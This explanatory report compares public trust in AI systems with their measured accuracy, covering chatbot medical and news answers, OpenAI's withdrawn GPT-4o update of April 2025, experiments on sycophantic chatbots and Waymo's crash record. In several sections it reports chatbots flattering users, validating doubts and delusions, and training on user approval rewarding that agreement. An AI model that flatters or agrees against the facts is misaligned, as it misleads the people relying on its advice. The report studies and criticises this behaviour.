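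| Rating | Doctors' replies | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I understand the reply | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People rated the accurate AI replies slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure. For trustworthiness the difference was 0.20 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is very little given that physicians had sorted the replies into two classes. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could all be due to chance. It is more worrying that people, on average, leaned towards following advice that physicians doubted.

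One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". The AI's reply is clear and sounds suitably cautious, but it leaves the patient considering the wrong operation. The doctor's reply is more useful but harder to read. Overall, participants said they understood the AI replies better than the doctors'. Length does not explain the preference for AI, because all three types of reply averaged between 40 and 47 words.

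The accuracy labels are less reliable than they look from the percentages. A reply counted as low accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so the category includes doubtful replies as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the replies. In a follow-up, six other physicians judged AI and doctors' replies without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who knew the source, rated the AI replies much lower than the doctors'.

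Knowing the source therefore seems to have affected the experts' verdicts, and some "low-accuracy" replies may have been as good as the doctors'. If so, the public was less mistaken to rate them alike. The comparison between the two kinds of AI reply is more reliable, since the physicians knew that both came from an AI.

A third experiment, with 100 people, added labels for the source. Participants found accurate AI replies more trustworthy when they were labeled "Doctor" than when the same replies were labeled "AI". The label made no significant difference to trust in inaccurate replies.

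Participants in these experiments only imagined being the patient, and they could not ask follow-up questions. A larger limitation is that the experiments used GPT-3, which was already old when the study came out. Shekar and colleagues expect the findings to apply to newer models because those also make things up. That is plausible, but it is only a prediction. Current models should give fewer bad answers, which would make a high level of trust more reasonable. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, so people might be no better at telling good answers from bad.

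More recent work tends to measure either trust or accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that risk cards lowered trust in health chatbots. But no health professional had validated the sample conversations, as the researchers told participants afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the answers warranted the higher or the lower level of trust.

Other researchers have tested chatbots' answers without asking users to rate them. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes two such tests, in BMJ Open and JAMA Network Open. Nicholas Tiller, who led the BMJ Open study, said some of the advice "would more than likely cause somebody harm" if they followed it. A repeat of the GPT-3 study with current models would need both physicians to grade the answers without knowing their source and patients to rate the same answers.

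### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of experts who disagree. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice and short-answer questions to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and describes two gaps between them. Researchers can estimate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

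The calibration gap is the difference between the user's confidence in an answer and the model's. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and has an average internal confidence of 60 percent. If users who read its explanations give its answers an average 80 percent chance of being right, the calibration gap is 20 points. Users also overestimate the model's accuracy by 20 points, because its confidence matches its accuracy in this example.

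The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its users can tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the model might be more confident in the right one 80 percent of the time, and users only 55 percent of the time. Users would then be missing most of the information that the model has. Someone who learns that chatbots make mistakes and lowers their confidence in every answer by 20 points would close the calibration gap in this example, but would be no better at telling which answers to reject.

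Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A company could therefore raise its chatbot's trust score by lengthening the explanations, without improving the answers.

The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, and people's confidence came to depend more on whether the answer was right. This method works only as far as the model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. If a model were confident in a false answer, its explanation would sound confident too, and users would believe it more.

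### News answers: surveys and an audit

For news, the trust and accuracy figures come from different studies. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey in nine countries, five of them in Europe. According to Simon's summary of its findings, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), 72 percent of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, compared with 75 percent of those who used it for factual questions and 76 percent of those who used it for advice.

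Another Reuters Institute survey, reported in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found much lower trust. It found that 20 percent of people overall trust news from AI chatbots, with 44 percent of chatbot users and 17 percent of non-users doing so. The trade magazine Press Gazette reports that the share in the UK is 6 percent. A journalist could therefore truthfully report trust in AI news answers as 6, 20, 44 or 72 percent, depending on the survey and the group of people chosen.

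The gap between 44 and 72 percent is the most surprising because both figures describe users. The surveys covered different countries, which may explain part of the gap, and the wording probably matters too. People may trust the answers they received to their own questions more than "news from AI chatbots" as a category, much as they may trust their own doctor more than doctors in general.

The overall figure also depends on adoption. About 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, and the three percentages fit together if that group is the "users":

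0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17 ≈ 20 percent.

If use tripled to 30 percent and each group kept its present level of trust, the overall figure would rise to 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 17, or about 25 percent. Public trust in AI news would grow by a quarter even if the answers' accuracy did not change. New users might be more sceptical than present ones, which would make the rise smaller.

The two surveys also lead to different accounts of why people use AI. In the survey with the lower figures, countries with more trust in chatbots for news also use them more, and the Reuters Institute infers that trust is important in the decision to use them. Simon concludes that trust does not seem central. When people gave their reasons for using AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers and only 21 percent chose more reliable information. Both accounts may be partly right, since people may want a minimum of trust before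 they try a chatbot and then keep using it because it is convenient. Most users do not claim that AI is more reliable than their other sources, so the number of users is poor evidence that it is.

The largest check of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim, affected 31 percent, and major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20 percent.

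The difference between 72 percent trust and 45 percent flawed answers does not measure overtrust, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. Someone who wants the gist of a story may reasonably trust a source that avoids major errors four times in five, but someone about to repeat a claim in public should not. The audit also dates from mid-2025, so the people surveyed in 2026 may have been using better models. The journalists, like the first group of physicians, knew they were judging AI, and they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience.

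Even so, the audit makes it hard to believe that users notice most of the errors. If one answer in five contains a major inaccuracy and errors occur independently, someone who asks five questions has a chance of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent,

of receiving at least one bad answer. After ten questions it is 89 percent. Regular users at the time of the audit had almost certainly met serious errors. Those who trust the answers anyway must have overlooked the errors, forgiven them or asked much easier questions than the journalists did.

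The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* describes people's trust in AI search answers as conditional and says many people report verifying answers about health or politics. In the 2026 data on chatbots, 9 percent of all respondents in 27 countries used them for news, and 4 percent said they always or often click through to the original news source. By that count, somewhat under half of the people who use chatbots for news click through regularly. Both findings are self-reported, and people who open a source may not compare it with the answer.

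A fairer comparison would measure trust in each assistant separately. The broadcasters found significant problems in 76 percent of Gemini's answers, more than twice the share for any of the other three. If trust followed quality, people who used Gemini for news in 2025 would have trusted it much less than other users trusted their assistants. The survey figures above combine all assistants, so they can't show whether this happened.

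### Which signs of quality people notice

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which helps to explain these mismatches. The model adapts psychologists' accounts of how people judge one another's personalities. People cannot directly see whether a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. Similarly, users cannot see a system's actual trustworthiness, so they infer a perceived trustworthiness from cues.

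A user can accurately infer a system's trustworthiness from a cue if four conditions hold. The system must provide a cue that is relevant, meaning that it correlates with trustworthiness, and available to the user. The user must detect the cue and use it in forming a judgement. If any condition fails, a trust score can be high for a bad system or low for a good one.

| Cue | Does it indicate accuracy? | What people did |
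|---|---|---|
| An invalid reference link | Yes, it weakens the support for a claim | Hardly anyone reacted to it |
| A random "helpful" percentage | No | Changed their ratings |
| A longer explanation | Not where extra length left accuracy unchanged | Became more confident |
| A medical error in a fluent reply | Yes | Lowered their ratings only slightly |
| Wording that reflects the model's confidence | Yes, if that confidence is a good guide | Judged the answers more accurately |

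Trust and accuracy diverged for different reasons in these cases. Most readers probably never noticed the evidence against the inflation answer, although it was relevant and one click away. The patient with air under the skin could see the AI's suggestion but would have needed medical training to recognise that it was wrong. People noticed and relied on the random percentages, which had no relation to accuracy, and a flattering tone can mislead in the same way. The model's internal confidence was relevant, but people had no access to it until the researchers put it into words.

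These differences affect how to improve people's judgement. A search engine could test its own links and remove or flag the dead ones, so that readers don't have to find them. Advice to "check the sources" would help with the inflation answer but much less with the medical one, since a patient may not understand the source either.

Schlicker and colleagues also describe how one person's or organisation's assessment, such as a certificate from a testing body, becomes a cue for the next person. The percentages in the search experiment imitate this process and show its weakness, because participants could not tell whether the numbers came from a real assessment. A published trust score can act as the same kind of cue. If people trust a product more after reading that most users trust it, the next survey will find more trust, even if nobody has tested the product.

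The model is theoretical and does not predict which cues people will use. Almost any experimental result can be explained afterward as a failure of one of its conditions. It is still useful in practice here because it lists what someone would have to establish before treating a trust score as evidence about a system.

### Whether experience would correct the mistakes

One objection to the experiments is that participants read a handful of unfamiliar answers and never found out which were wrong. Real users return to the same product for months, so they might learn from its mistakes, and their trust might then follow its accuracy far more closely.

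Studies that give people feedback partly support this. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had participants make predictions with the help of a computer model and then showed them how well it had done. Both the accuracy the researchers had stated and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust. In validation studies of trust questionnaires, scores also drop sharply when a failure is visible.

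Feedback can also lower trust too far. Schlicker and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate automated systems at first and to underestimate them after seeing them fail. The best-known evidence for the second tendency is a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen a human forecaster make larger errors.

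Outside the laboratory, how closely trust follows accuracy depends largely on whether people find out that an answer was wrong. Suppose nine coughs in ten clear up within two weeks whatever the patient does. A chatbot that gives worthless advice about coughs will then seem to have been right nine times in ten. Someone who reads an invented detail in a news summary may never see the correction. Experience should therefore teach people more about a chatbot's accuracy on tasks such as cooking or coding, where a bad answer soon fails, than on many health and news questions.

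The search experiment gave participants a small chance to learn how reliable the answers were, since they could click a link and find it broken. They spent the most time and clicked most on their first query, so Li and Aral tested whether an invalid link in the first answer reduced trust in that answer or in later ones. They found no significant effect on either. A broken link is much weaker feedback than being told that an answer is false, but it is closer to the feedback that search engine users get.

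Frequent users also trusted AI answers more than other participants did, just as chatbot users in the news survey trusted chatbots more than non-users did. This is the opposite of what might be expected if experience mainly revealed hidden errors. Frequent users may have learned that the answers are usually good, or people who got bad answers may have stopped using the product. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first use, grade the answers they receive, and keep surveying those who stop.

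## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as evidence for release

OpenAI can gauge what users think of ChatGPT without surveying them, by looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers and how often they return. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, based on such figures. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

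### What OpenAI checked before the launch

At the time, OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers found it slightly "off" |
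| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test, a trial that compares versions among a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. According to the company, the expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

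OpenAI then had to weigh good test results and user approval against the impressions of a few experts. It says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called the decision "the wrong call" and said the experts had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is harsher. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version OpenAI released had won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. That conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing,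 unless the team gave its warning in some other way. In both accounts, however, staff noticed a problem that the figures had not shown, and management relied on the figures.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

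OpenAI has not fully explained why users in the trial liked a model that the public soon complained about. One possible reason is that people in a small trial see only their own conversations. A user might enjoy a compliment on a business plan and become suspicious only when other people post the same compliment for much worse plans.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the process, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned a trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. These changes make user approval less decisive. But in its first notice about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term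 user satisfaction, which is still a measure of user approval.

### Approval and return rates in place of trust

OpenAI did not measure trust before the launch, since a thumbs-up records approval of an answer and a return rate records adoption. But the company concluded that the model was fit to release because people liked it and came back to it, much as someone might cite a trust survey to show that a product is good.

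An A/B test is better evidence than a survey in one respect, because it assigns versions to users at random. Participants in OpenAI's test may well have preferred the update, as the results indicated, but the company drew the wrong conclusion from that preference.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people trust a sycophantic model more. They first measured how common sycophancy is. Given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, 11 leading models took the poster's side in 51 percent of the cases where the community had ruled against the poster. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do far more often than human advisers, who did so 39 percent of the time. The study's headline figure,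 that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three sets of prompts, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human baseline is zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as the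 opposite. The sycophantic version affirmed people about as often as commercial models did, so the experiment did not depend on extreme flattery.

An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the questions participants answered. They rated their trust on two scales. Performance trust has four items: whether the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust has six, including whether it is truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity. In this report's terms, both scales measure perceived trustworthiness. Participants also rated the quality of the response, how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour.

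The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic response than after a critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dilemma, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, varied source (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
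| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical response, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received a sycophantic one.

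In the studies that validated trust questionnaires, a failure that participants could recognise lowered trust by about two points. Here, sycophancy raised trust by about half a point, because participants experienced it as good advice. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

As in the cross-cultural study of moral advisers, lower trust in AI did not make it less influential. In the second experiment, participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had. Their trust was 0.56 points lower for performance and 1.09 points lower for morality, but the sycophantic reply changed their view of the conflict just as much.

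The experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap in trust could arise because flattery raised trust, because criticism lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that they tried neutral replies but that people often read them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot condemned participants whatever they had done. Some of them probably had good reason to trust it less.

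In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most want to continue with. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent of people, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

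Their three-week study of 1,364 participants bears on OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot every other day consistently found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood over time. A company that collected satisfaction ratings for three weeks instead of three days would therefore still have picked the sycophantic version. But participants in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), which a product team has little reason to ask about.

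The harm also looks smaller when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. Part of the effect on apologies in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the critical responses prompting people to apologise.

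### How training on approval rewards the fault

According to OpenAI's second account, the model writes responses to a prompt during training, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. For the April update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

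A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of an answer but not why. Suppose users are mistaken about something in 30 of every 100 conversations. They approve of 80 percent of answers that agree with them and 60 percent of answers that correct them. An honest model agrees in 70 conversations and corrects the user in 30, so its approval rate is

0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 60 = 74 percent.

A model that always agrees gets 80 percent approval. Training on approval would push a model that corrects every mistake towards always agreeing, and the resulting model would then do better in an A/B test even though it leaves 30 mistakes uncorrected.

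Users could prevent this by noticing the false agreement. If they spot it in a share *s* of those 30 conversations and withhold their approval, the agreeable model gets

56 + 24 × (1 − *s*) percent,

which falls below 74 only if *s* is greater than a quarter. In this example, approval favours the honest model as long as users catch more than one in four of the cases in which the other model wrongly agrees with them. That may be realistic for a broken piece of code. It is much less so for a quarrel with a friend, since a person who knew they were in the wrong would hardly need the advice.

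Training a model on user ratings can also make those ratings less useful for catching the problem in testing. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as part of both the training and the testing of this update. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A trust questionnaire would have had the same weakness. If agreement raises trust and return rates, as it did in the experiments, a company that trains or selects its models for either will get more agreement, and both figures will rise.

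Data from a real product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or writing all of a user's romantic messages. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

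Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from those who don't. Still, a company that looked only at user ratings would have counted these conversations as successes.

### How far approval is to blame

Researchers have long suspected that models learn sycophancy from people's preferences between answers. Two studies from late 2026 suggest this is only part of the explanation.

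Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. For each, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
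| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the part of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless because the users were right. In Chatbot Arena, however, people strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Of the three datasets, it is also the most similar to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, since ordinary users were judging answers to their own questions. The same people might choose differently if a researcher asked them to judge the answers impartially.

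*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. On this evidence, a developer who removed user approval from training would still have a sycophantic model.

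These results are compatible with OpenAI's account. The three models are small and learned from published preference data, whereas OpenAI added ratings from a live product to a model that was already in use. Even if sycophancy comes mostly from earlier stages, developers still have to notice and remove it, and a release process that relies on user approval gives them little reason to.

The strongest evidence against a runaway effect comes from an experiment with 1,500 people in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Participants faced tasks such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments, and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it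 supported the participant's leaning. But it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them useful information.

The more sycophantic chatbot did this less well, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They conclude that the market is not pushing companies to make models more sycophantic.

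This result seems to contradict the other experiments, but they used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable model with an even more agreeable one. Approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level users like best. Subject matter may also contribute to the difference, since people have less of their self-image at stake in an investment task than in a quarrel.

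If approval rises with sycophancy up to a point and then falls, the public's reaction in April 2025 makes sense. Users will object to a model that is much more sycophantic than they like, so their feedback limits how sycophantic a product can become. But the level they like most may not be the level that gives them the best advice, and their ratings would not show the difference.

Preferences also vary between people. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. They were attached to a model whose earlier fault was public knowledge, though they were using a different version from the one OpenAI had withdrawn. The group is too small to show what most users want.

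### What user feedback can catch

Feedback is still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real-world use reveals problems its own tests do not anticipate. For example, two days of public use of the April update revealed what the test sets had missed. People also approve of chatbots for good reasons. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, talking to the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate, so they would have been justified in preferring it to no help.

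A developer can learn more from complaints than from praise. A complaint means that a user noticed a problem, and the developer can read the conversation to see whether the user was right. Users may praise a good answer or a bad one that they didn't recognise as bad. Complaints can therefore help a company a lot in deciding which faults to fix, but an absence of complaints is little evidence about faults that users enjoy. Strong praise can even be a sign of a problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive began receiving emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as never before, and some of the chatbot's conversations with users turned out to involve delusions.

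### Measuring sycophancy directly

To find out whether a model is sycophantic, a tester has to know when agreement is justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use an automated grader that first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, disputed among experts or a matter of personal values. The grader then places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags a response only if the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, so it doesn't penalize a model for agreeing with a user who is right. The grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 test items.

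Other tests don't check whether agreement was warranted. *FIGS* (2026) compares several of them. One, SycEval, challenges a model's answer and records whether it then changes between right and wrong. When *FIGS* re-examined 40 responses flagged by this method, 9 were valid corrections. Another, ELEPHANT, counts signs such as warmth and hedging, so a kind reply to a grieving user makes the score worse. Training a model to do well on this test could make it colder rather than more honest, the reverse of the problem with thumbs ratings. Yang and colleagues used both tests, so their scores probably count some appropriate behaviour as sycophantic.

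Wording matters in these tests, as it did in the developer survey. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46 percent of their answers on average. It also notes that most tests use one fixed script for the user's objection, and that researchers rarely check whether their automated judges' ratings of sycophancy match people's.

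A test can also miss sycophancy if it leaves out information about the user that the model would have in normal use. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases. A model that passes with anonymous test questions may still flatter its daily users, who contribute most to its return rates.

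## Self-driving cars: public trust compared with crash records

A car crash leaves evidence such as dents, injuries and paperwork, unlike much of the bad advice that chatbots give. US companies that operate driverless cars must report their crashes, including many minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Researchers can therefore compare people's trust in these cars with a count of failures that does not depend on what passengers noticed.

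### Public trust and fear

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed Americans about self-driving vehicles since 2016. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that in January 2025, 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. It also reports that 53 percent would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, a driverless taxi.

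AAA reports trust and fear as alternatives. In 2024, 9 percent of drivers trusted self-driving vehicles. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that 66 percent were afraid and 25 percent were unsure, so the three groups add up to 100 percent. Someone who fears self-driving vehicles but still trusts them, like a nervous flyer who trusts the pilot, would have no accurate answer to give.

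Trust in self-driving cars has stayed low. It was 12 percent in AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) and, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, 15 percent in 2022. The rise from 9 to 13 percent between 2024 and 2025 is barely larger than the sampling error for the difference between the two years, which is nearly 4 points if the two samples are similar in size. AAA's margin of 4.4 points applies to shares near 50 percent. For shares this small, the margin is closer to 3 points in each year.

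Fear has changed more. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reported that 71 percent of respondents were afraid, up from 63 percent before several publicised incidents in 2018, the year an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. AAA changed its method in 2020, so these figures are not directly comparable with later ones. Fear rose again from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, an increase covered in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Greg Brannon of AAA linked that increase to crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on driver assistance. If Brannon is right, the growing fear of self-driving cars was partly a reaction to crashes in cars that were not fully self-driving.

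More recent polls are no more favorable. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, 71 percent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Gallup found in April 2026 that confidence in the cars' safety had declined since 2018, although more people expected them to be common within five years.

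### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis in several US cities. Its cars passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, the month of the Pew survey (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). By the end of June, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

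Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers, which its researchers build from police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also adjust the benchmark's count of injury crashes upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

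The counts in the table are calculated from the percentage differences and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
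| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so the objections concern whether the comparison is fair. The exact percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, even though its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Most of the gap between the two percentages therefore comes from the human rates, which rest on weaker data.

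Waymo still has far fewer injury crashes than expected under assumptions much less favorable to it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's 183 is 74 percent lower. Phoenix has the lowest human rate of the five areas, 1.95 per million miles. Applying that rate to all of Waymo's mileage gives 529 expected crashes, and Waymo's total is still 65 percent lower.

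Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo concedes that a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their rate of serious crashes were 30 percent below the average, roughly the share of US road deaths that involve a drunk driver, the expected number of crashes would fall from 58 to about 41, compared with Waymo's 3. The average is still the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its streets safer, but a careful, sober driver who takes one instead of driving gains less safety than the average driver would.

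Robotaxis also travel empty between customers, which can lower their injury counts because there is nobody inside to be hurt. The airbag figures largely avoid this problem, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

A more serious concern is that Waymo staff did much of the research, and the company has an interest in the result. Operators can also leave failures out of their reports. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report about a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. However, Waymo's crash reports are public, so other researchers can use them to repeat the calculation.

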